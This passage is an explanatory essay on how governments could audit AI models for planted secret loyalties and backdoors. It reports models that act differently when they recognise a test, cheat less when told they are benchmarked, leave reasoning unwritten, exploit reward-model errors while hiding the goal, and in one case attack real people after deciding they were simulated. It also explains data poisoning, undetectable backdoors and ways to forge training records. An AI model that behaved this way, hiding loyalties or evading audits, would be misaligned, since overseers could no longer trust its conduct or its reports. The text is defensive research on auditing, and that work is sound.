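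The attacker also can't easily evade a count, built up over time, of who wins real near-ties. Disguising the bias as a preference for some other trait hides it from a test that swaps the firms' names, but the faction's firms still win more than their share of contracts, because the bias was planted to produce that result. If a loyalty works through many small advantages, they will show up in the results for anyone who suspects the right beneficiary and has enough cases. It is much harder to detect a loyalty that takes effect only once, for a single large gain.

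### Models that recognise a test

An attacker may not have to prepare the model for each test if the model can recognise tests itself. A model with a strategic loyalty would weigh the risk of exposure, and would have the most obvious reason to behave well during an audit.

Frontier models already often consider whether they are being tested. On 2 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its testing of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

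A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result, and there is less evidence on whether its behaviour changes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own audits, which examined the model's internals as well as its answers. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

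A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work covered one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It tested for cheating, not loyalty, but a model that cheats less when told it is being tested could presumably also favour a faction less.

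If a disloyal model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, the number of clean tests needed to bring suspicion down to 1% rises from the 165,000 calculated earlier to 1.65 million. If it recognises every test, no number of clean tests is enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The same report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a planted loyalty, as low.

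AISI's results also make a model's written reasoning a less dependable place for auditors to catch it deciding to behave. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Favouring one of two nearly equal bids takes far less thought than a competition problem, so a model ranking bids might do it without writing anything incriminating.

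AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour takes a long chain of reasoning. A model that plotted for several weeks to bring a general to power would probably have to write down much of its planning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's summary, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

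Test awareness weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour. During one of AISI's evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. So if a bid-ranking model favours faction X in an audit, its supplier should not be able to dismiss the result by saying that the model knew the tenders were fake. The mismatch between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is also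 a reason for caution about relying on a model's own account of whom it serves.

The best way to counter test awareness is to make tests that look exactly like real work. A procurement ministry is well placed to do this because it has years of real tenders and can mix altered copies in with the live ones. If a disloyal bid-ranking model can't tell them apart, it must either risk being caught whenever it favors the faction it secretly serves or rank bids fairly every time. Ranking fairly every time would keep its loyalty hidden, but the faction wouldn't get any contracts from it. An army would find this method harder to use because it can stage exercises but can't easily simulate a convincing coup often enough to test which side its AI system takes.

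## Can examining a model's internal workings show whom it serves?

If an army can't stage a coup convincing enough to test its AI system, it could examine the system's internals instead. In a white-box audit, the auditor has the model's weights and can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. A model that detects a test can give answers that hide a loyalty, but hiding every trace of that loyalty in its activations may be harder. Researchers have several tools for finding such traces, though they have mostly tried them on hidden behaviours other than loyalty.

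### Knowing a name, liking it and serving it

A bid-ranking model trained on the country's newspapers will have activations associated with faction X, as it will for faction Y and for football. Finding them would show only that the model has information about X. To show loyalty, an auditor has to find that X affects choices it should not affect, such as which of two hospital software bids the model ranks higher.

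Even that could be a liking rather than a loyalty. 2vane, in *LoyalLens*, a small software project, proposes a way to tell them apart. The auditor gives the model many decisions in which the principal has more or less to gain, and fits a line that in simplified form is

favour shown to the principal = α + β × what the principal has at stake.

If α is large, the model favours the principal whatever the stakes, as it would if it simply liked the principal. If β is large, the favour grows with what the principal stands to gain, so the principal's interests are part of the model's reason for choosing. A bid-ranker has a large α if it adds half a point to X's bids for both a €10,000 order of chalk and a €50 million hospital. It has a large β if it adds nothing for the chalk and three points for the hospital, and this second pattern should worry the ministry more.

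That test uses only the model's decisions. To look inside, auditors often use a *probe*, a simple formula (usually a weighted sum of activations) that predicts something such as whether the model is about to favour X. The auditor fits the formula to labelled examples and then applies it to new cases. But a probe can fit its examples perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this with models that learn, or are instructed, to deceive rivals but not allies. These models tell allies the truth, so a probe fitted only to those cases could be tracking either the truth or the model's answer. If it tracks the answer, it gets the truth backwards when the model deceives a rival. Similarly, if X's firms happened to submit the cheapest bids in the auditor's examples, a "loyalty probe" might be measuring price.

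A *sparse autoencoder* lets the auditor examine a model without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. Researchers work out what each feature represents by reading the texts in which it is active. One might respond to road building and another to bribery. The auditor can list the features that are active while the model ranks a bid, and can switch one off to see whether the ranking changes. If switching off the feature for faction X changed the winner of a software contract, the ministry would have direct evidence that the model's representation of X had influenced the choice.

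### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025 to test how well auditors could use such tools. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four other teams had to find out what it was.

The objective concerned *reward models*, the AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring another model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model that these errors were real and trained it to exploit some of them. It then began to exploit the others too, which suggests that it was pursuing high scores and hadn't just learned some odd habits. They also trained it never to admit this goal.

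The teams knew none of this. After a period of open investigation, each team was told of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that had a representative sample of the training data succeeded, and the one team without any failed. The decisive step was finding a very small set of training documents about the errors of reward models. After that, a team could get the full list from the documents or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

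The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that might have concerning behaviours, then browsed the active features until they led to the incriminating training documents. The team later found those documents equally well with an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the success may not have depended on examining the model's internal workings.

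The autoencoder did better when the auditor started from the behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar training text turns up only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' errors, and the researchers turned these on and off to confirm that they made the model add chocolate. An auditor of the bid-ranker would want this kind of evidence, because they could start from a suspicious ranking without knowing whose name to look for.

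But the model was probably easier to audit than one with a real secret loyalty would be. Somebody had written documents explaining its objective, which a competent faction would avoid doing. One of the researchers says in a comment that 2.4% of the texts the model wrote from an empty prompt revealed something about the errors, and calls this an artefact of its training. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions about why some teams did better than others, because there were only four.

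### AuditBench

A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent instead of human auditors. The researchers built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these behaviours is a loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them good evasive answers or, more strictly, by also penalising them for confessing.

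The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was correct, which is a generous standard.

| Extra tool | Does it use the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
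| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | No | 53.2% |
| Many opening words for the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote up to 100 prompts at a time for the three best tools. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

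White-box tools helped only with the easiest models. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same milder training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the auditor's success rate by 3 or 4 percentage points, partly because they produced false leads. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, a problem that also complicates direct questioning.

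These averages cover all 14 behaviours, so a ministry can't use them to estimate how often the auditor would find a loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also used some of the loyalty models while developing their tools, so good results on those models would be less impressive. Another of the behaviours, "contextual optimism", is a useful comparison because the model favours a particular group, as the bid-ranker does. It gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this behaviour. With the milder training against confession, having the model write the user's part revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, because the invented users kept saying they worked for Anthropic.

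A model's internals do not necessarily contain less evidence than its answers, because in some cases the auditor misread evidence that was there. For a model that cheats on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. However, the behaviours came from brief extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn can leave unusually readable traces. A loyalty that developed gradually over all of training could be harder to find.

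### Training the suspect a little

Some auditors change the model to see how it responds. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a model which already does something in rare circumstances should need only a small change to do it everywhere.

1. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, such as evaluations that award a contract to X's firm because it is X's.
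2. The auditor trains the model on these for a short time, often 100 steps, but lets only a small random fraction *p* of the trainable weights change. A judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour in new cases.
3. The auditor repeats the training from the start with all the trainable weights free to change, and compares the scores.
4. The auditor does the same with a control, either another model that shouldn't have the behaviour or a different behaviour that this model shouldn't have.

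The comparison is a ratio:

*R* = score after training a fraction *p* of the weights / score after training all of them.

If the bid-ranker trained to favour faction X scores 40 out of 100 after the limited training and 80 after the full training, *R* is 0.5. If the same exercise with faction Y gives 4 and 80, *R* is 0.05, and the model was apparently much closer to favouring X than Y. The limited training has to change enough weights for the model to learn something, but not so many that it can learn anything.

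Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. Ten methods of eliciting a confession failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved counterparts, but limited training succeeded, usually with 3–10% of the weights. The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable weights, *R* was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

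The method remains untested on loyalties. Before applying it to AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, Kane and colleagues checked whether each showed its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Seven of 13 passed, and limited training distinguished all seven from the original. The model loyal to Russia failed the check. Its loyalty may have been weak, but the judge was looking for conclusions that favoured Russia, so a model that chose its facts selectively while reaching neutral conclusions would also have failed.

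The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers did pass the test, but the examples for it praised bad proposals from people such as a bookshop manager and never mentioned Anthropic. The result therefore shows that the model quickly learned to give undeserved praise, not that the test could identify whom it favoured.

A ministry would also need a new set of examples for each suspect and each kind of favour. A famous faction might be easier to teach than an obscure one simply because the model knows more about it, so Y would have to be about as well known as X for the comparison to be fair. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

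### Training a copy that keeps secrets badly

An attacker can pass a trait from one model to another through innocuous data, and an auditor can use the same effect against the attacker. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) asked AuditBench models ordinary chat questions and trained a copy of the original Llama model to imitate the answers. They hoped the copy would learn the hidden behaviour faster than it learned to hide it.

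The students confessed more often than the suspect models they were trained on. With a neutral prompt, the suspects confessed about 4% of the time on average and the students 16%. With a prompt that pressed for a hidden goal, the suspects confessed 22% of the time and the students 65%. (Each student's figure comes from the point in its training when it confessed most.) Removing every example in which the suspect visibly displayed its behaviour did not significantly change how often the students confessed. A student trained on a model with nothing to hide hardly ever confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours, so the training wasn't simply producing false confessions.

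The loyalty to Russia was one of the 14 behaviours, so the result is more relevant to a government than most. But it covers only models that had learned their behaviour from documents, since those seem best able to describe it. The improvement was much smaller for models with the stricter training against confession, and for student models that started from a different base model. A government would therefore need the supplier to provide an earlier version of the suspect model, and have to trust that the supplier had not already compromised that version.

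### Early tests on loyalty itself

Few tests have examined the internal workings of models with a planted loyalty, and the most direct result comes from the 2vane project, which compares pairs of very small models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion weights. Both models in a pair are trained on the same data except for about 120 words or parts of words, which favour a fictional principal in one model's data and nobody in the other's. A probe distinguished the loyal model from the other perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal.

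2vane contrasts this perfect score with the 0% that Lamerton and Roger obtained when they questioned models without knowing the principal. The comparison is unfair because their auditor had to discover a loyalty, whereas the probe has to distinguish between two models, one already labelled as loyal. A probe for one principal also failed for another, so an auditor would need to know which principal to test for before starting. By the project's own formula, the models had a large α but no convincing β, so the probe had found only a planted liking.

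Apart Research held a hackathon on 24–26 July 2026 that invited work on such probes, among other approaches. One participant's paper, *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* (2026), reports that a model denied any loyalty when asked but recommended laxer treatment for its principal than for another company in the same situation. This result is encouraging for tests that swap names, but it comes from one model audited over a weekend, and the paper gives no counts of how often the difference appeared. More thorough work may follow, since the research programme MATS lists white-box audits of secretly loyal models among its projects in *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*.

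### Backdoors that no auditor can detect

Better tools might not be enough, because some hidden behaviours are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. The paper proves that, in two settings, the bank could not detect this.

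| | Auditor has only inputs and outputs | Auditor also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types, one using random features and one with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems, such as some about lattices, are hard to solve |
| Guarantee | No feasible search finds even one input on which the altered and original models differ | No feasible test distinguishes a model with a backdoor from an honest one |

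The guarantees hold against any auditor with realistic computing power, including one using methods not yet invented. The paper concludes that anyone using a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume it could contain a backdoor.

The white-box proof doesn't rule out detecting a loyalty in a large language model, because it covers only two types of model, both far simpler than the ones governments now use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to some language models, but it needs a stronger cryptographic assumption. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this extension requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. A ministry could reasonably refuse to buy a model whose supplier had scrambled part of it.

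The theorem also applies only to certain hidden behaviour. For a backdoor to be undetectable, the altered model must behave like the honest one on practically every ordinary input. A bid-ranker that responds to a secret password could meet that condition, but one that favours X's firms in near-ties could not. Near-ties are part of its normal work, so anyone with an honest version could find cases where the two rank bids differently. A loyalty that affects many tasks would fail the condition for the same reason. The theorem does not rule out detecting such loyalties, though they may be very hard to find in practice.

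How the attacker planted the behaviour also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only insert examples into the training data cannot teach a model a trigger too complicated for an auditor with as many labelled examples to learn. This is because the auditor can run the same training procedure on those examples and learn to recognise the trigger too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the auditor either both succeeded or both failed.

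This is of limited use to an auditor, because somebody first has to supply examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests that these could come from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigations after an incident. A ministry that already had hundreds of tenders containing the faction's password would know it had a problem, so the proof would not help it discover the password, only block the next one of the same kind.

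### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detection can fail, some researchers have tried to make backdoors harmless without looking for them. One approach is to train the model a little more, but Goldwasser and Kim's paper shows that some undetectable backdoors survive this. Another is to add random noise to each input, which can disrupt the small alterations an attacker uses to trigger a backdoor. But the defender has to know roughly how large those alterations are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger ones.

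Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that removal is sometimes possible even for undetectable backdoors, and without access to the weights. It depends on the structure of the correct answers. As a simple illustration, imagine that the right score for a bid were just a weighted sum of its price, quality and delivery time. To score bid *x* safely, the ministry could make up a random bid *r*, ask the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtract:

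score(*x*) = score(*x* + *r*) − score(*r*).

The model never sees *x*, so a signal hidden in *x* has no effect. But if the scores were a simple sum, the ministry could calculate them in a spreadsheet and wouldn't need the model. Judging whether a builder's safety plan is convincing has no known structure of this kind, and *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that no efficient defence exists for some sufficiently complicated classes of function. The subtraction also works only if the model scores the made-up bids correctly. It could neutralise a password that almost never appears, but if the model also misjudges ordinary bids, the ministry would be subtracting one biased score from another.

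## What could training records prove about whom a model serves?

Testing a bid-ranker and examining its internals both start from the finished model. A ministry could instead ask how the supplier made it. A model's *provenance* is its documented history: the data and code that went into it, the training runs, and the people who made changes. Nobody can reconstruct this history from the weights, so someone has to record it during training in a form that someone else can check.

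To prove from records alone that the bid-ranker serves the public, the supplier would have to establish five separate claims.

| Claim | Available evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry is running the weights that the auditor tested | Matching fingerprints of the two files, and a signed hardware report on what is running | The hardware maker could be dishonest, or someone could steal its keys |
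| Those weights came from the stated training run | Copies of the model saved during the run, which an auditor can connect by repeating parts of the training | Repeated training rarely gives exactly the same weights, which leaves room for forgery |
| The run used the stated data and code | Fingerprints of the data and code, fixed before training | A few hundred extra documents are hard to notice |
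| Nobody made changes outside the log | A log that nobody can alter unnoticed, with outsiders holding copies of its fingerprints | A log covers only what somebody entered in it |
| The stated data and code do not themselves create a loyalty | Reading the data and testing the model | Records cannot establish this |

If the claim in the top row fails, all the other evidence may be about the wrong model. Forethought distinguishes three levels of security at AI companies. At the weakest level, a company audits its trained model but can't reliably stop somebody from swapping it for another. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were at this level. At the middle level, the company prevents swaps, and at the strongest, it also tracks all the training data in a tamper-proof way.

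### Is this the model that the auditor tested?

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, often 64 characters long. Changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a well-designed hash. An auditor can therefore use the hash to identify exactly which model passed.

1. After testing the bid-ranker, the auditor computes the hash of its weights.
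2. The auditor states that the model with this hash passed, and signs the statement with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature using a matching public key.
3. The ministry computes the hash of the file on its own server and compares the two.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this comparison while the model is in use and requiring several people to approve any replacement. The system prompt needs a hash too, because someone could put a backdoor's password there without changing the weights.

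A matching hash shows only that the right file is on the disk, and a ministry that sends its tenders to the supplier's servers can't even check that. *Attestation* lets hardware report what it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run many AI models.

1. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
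2. When the server starts, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads. It also encrypts the memory, so that not even the server's operating system can read or alter what is inside.
3. The hardware signs a report containing that hash.
4. The ministry checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The software has to check the weights in turn before using them.

The ministry trusts the signature because of a chain of five certificates that ends with NVIDIA's own, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system. So it has to trust NVIDIA, much as buyers of Crypto AG's cipher machines had to trust that company. It also has to trust that nobody has extracted a key. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh warn in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that clients lose all security guarantees if an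 attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU.

Developers could in principle also run the training inside protected hardware. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes this as often impractical for large models on older equipment, where only the main processor has a protected area. It proposes keeping the model and the checking program in that area, sending the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs, and recomputing a random sample of the results.

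### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A developer can make a training log tamper-evident by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*).

If someone later changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An outsider who holds only the latest hash will notice that the log no longer matches. But if no outsider holds any of the hashes, the developer can change entry 40, recompute the hashes from that entry onward and present a consistent log.

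Banerjee and Aarne would ideally record every training step, including the weights before and after, the data and the random seeds, but they expect this to create major storage problems. A fairly small model, with 1.6 billion weights at two bytes each, takes up 3.2 gigabytes, and saving it at each of 80,000 steps would fill about 260 terabytes. The hashes alone would take up a few megabytes, so a practical log keeps a hash of every step but saves a full copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, only occasionally.

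### Proof-of-training-data

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues introduced the idea of checking a training run from its checkpoints. A developer keeps checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

The check's weakness is that it requires only a close match. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains, it shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible. Other researchers soon found ways to forge a training history. A forger can work backwards from the finished model, for example by claiming that training started from weights very near the final ones, or by making up data that pushes the weights in the desired direction.

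*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a stricter protocol to stop this. The protocol is meant to convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

1. Before training, the developer hashes every training example and combines the hashes into a random seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Altering one example gives a completely different order, so a forger can't choose convenient data afterwards.
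2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints. In the main experiments there was one for every 1,000 of 18,000 steps.
3. The developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor confirms that the seed and starting weights are correct.
4. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has just learned from the data that supposedly came before it. Models are temporarily better at predicting text they have recently seen. The auditor measures this as the average error on unseen text minus the error on the training example, and looks for a jump at the right checkpoint.
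5. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights, then repeats the training for any suspicious stretches and a few random ones.

Step 4 needs about 1% of the data. The new tests take 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting any repeated training. The tests caught a developer who spliced two runs together, one who faked checkpoints by averaging real ones, and one who claimed to have used more data than it had.

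Undeclared extra data is harder to catch because the auditor can't test whether the model remembers a document the auditor has never seen. In one experiment, repeating a stretch of training revealed that 5% more data had been added from a different source, but that 5% was about 25 million tokens (words or parts of words). The 250 documents that can plant a backdoor would total perhaps 340,000 tokens at ordinary length, about 70 times fewer. Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights.

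It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning either, in which a model learns partly from its own attempts, because nobody can fix the data from those attempts before training starts. This gap is serious for a government because reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training, the stage at which an insider would probably tamper with a model that ranks bids.

### Why repeated training gives a different model

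The auditor has to settle for "close" because honest training usually doesn't give the same weights every time, due to how computers round. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. GPUs add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the hardware, and the differences accumulate over a training run. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give different results when it schedules its work differently.

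Some engineers think the difficulty of reproducing a training run is exaggerated. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute, which regards it as a set of well-understood engineering problems. That seems fair for a developer repeating its own run on its own machines. An independent auditor usually has different machines, and getting identical results on them has required special methods.

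Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate at higher precision than the final model needs, round the results, and record which way it rounded in borderline cases. The auditor copies those choices when repeating the run. This produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models of up to 117 million weights. Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle, although the auditor first has to repeat the whole run. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. Seventeen rounds are enough to find the disputed step among 100,000, and a court could then have only that step repeated.

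In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report the largest exactly repeatable training run described here. Their company, Gensyn, fixed the order of every calculation and trained a model of 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion words or parts of words. Anyone can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. The training used 48 powerful GPUs for nearly 28 days, so repeating all of it on one of those GPUs would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues hope many volunteers will each check a few steps.

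This method made training about five times slower than it is with standard optimised software. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on a tenth of the data used for a comparable open model, and it does worse on most benchmarks. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept that slowdown voluntarily. The training run also covered only pretraining.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a compromise that requires much less computation. A program running alongside the training records a compact summary of the weights after each update and a hash of the data. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and checks whether the results match. Training a model with two billion weights took at most 19% longer with this system. In experiments on smaller models, it detected harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time.

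Those experiments spread the undeclared data evenly through training, and an attacker might not. If the program repeats a fraction *p* of the steps and *k* steps contain undeclared data, the chance of repeating at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1% and 250 poisoned documents in 250 different steps, this chance is 92%. If the attacker puts all 250 into one step, it is 1%. This calculation doesn't cover whether poisoning concentrated in one step would still plant the backdoor and survive the training that follows. But a developer worried about a capable insider should probably have someone repeat every step of the final stages.

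### Proof without repetition

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show anyone that a calculation gave the claimed result without revealing the private data used in it. The person checking the proof doesn't have to trust a hardware maker. Checking takes seconds at most, but producing a proof takes a great deal of computation. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), such proofs of training are feasible only for "useful, albeit limited, models".

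Such proofs are still far too slow for pretraining, but they are now practical for some smaller jobs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report on *low-rank fine-tuning*, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If a supplier adapted a general model to rank bids in 1,000 such steps, the proofs would take roughly one and a half to three days on one GPU. A national procurement system could afford that. The proof would show that the supplier used the data it had committed to, but not that the data was impartial.

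Proving that a model with 13 billion weights produced a particular answer takes up to 15 minutes for a text of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). No ministry would do this for every bid, but a firm that lost a €50 million hospital contract could reasonably demand proof that the approved model had ranked the bids, even if long documents made the proof take days.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a model's test score rather than how it was trained. The developer first commits to the model's weights by publishing a kind of hash. The auditor chooses the test only after this commitment, and the developer then proves how the committed model scored. The score can be the gap between two sets of questions, so an auditor could run the name-swapping test while the supplier keeps its weights secret. The order matters because a provider who knows the audit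 data beforehand can cheat. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a provider can get a model certified as over 99% accurate when it is less than 30% accurate on fresh data. Even in the right order, how much the proof reveals depends on the auditor's test.

| Work | Largest model | Cost | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
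| Choi and colleagues | 124 million weights in the main experiments | 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated training | The declared data largely accounts for the model |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | The auditor repeats the whole run | The auditor's run gives identical weights |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times the normal training time | A random 1% of updates match the declared ones |
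| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About 5 times the normal training time | Each step that somebody repeats is exactly as declared |
| Fine-tuning proofs reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step | The step used the committed data and weights |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations on a short text | The committed model got the stated score |

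### A compromised builder

All of these checks depend on software that somebody could have compromised. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described one such attack in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a *compiler* turns it into a file that a machine can run.

1. The attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
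2. The attacker adds a further alteration, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it puts both alterations into the new version.
3. The attacker builds this compiler and then deletes both alterations from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong. But the compiler's executable file still contains the trick and passes it on to each compiler built with it. A secretly loyal model that helps to train its successor could pass on its loyalty in much the same way.

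David Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a defence called *diverse double-compiling* in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares this second result, bit by bit, with the suspect file. The intermediate compiler may look different from the suspect one, but if both faithfully follow the same source code, they should produce identical files. If the final files differ, and nothing else about the build varied, the suspect compiler contains something its source code doesn't. The unrelated compiler needn't be perfect, or even generally trustworthy, so long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

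This defence works for the software that trains a model, and Gensyn's run could use it. The run's volunteers all repeat steps with the company's proprietary library of calculations. If that library contained a trick, it would affect the original run and every repetition in the same way, so all the hashes would still match. A second library, written independently to follow the same fixed order of calculation, would remove most of that worry.

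The comparison with compilers fails when a model takes the place of the compiler. Suppose an older model wrote the examples used to train the bid-ranker. The ministry could follow Wheeler's approach and have an unrelated model write them instead. But that model would write different examples, so the retrained bid-ranker would have different weights even if the original were honest. The ministry could only compare how the two systems behave. If they disagreed mostly about faction X's bids, that would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove a secret loyalty.

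Wheeler's method also relies on clean source code being reassuring, and it is, because the code specifies what the program will do. Training data gives no such specification of a model's behavior, and a model can even pick up a trait from data that looks innocuous.

### When the developer keeps the log

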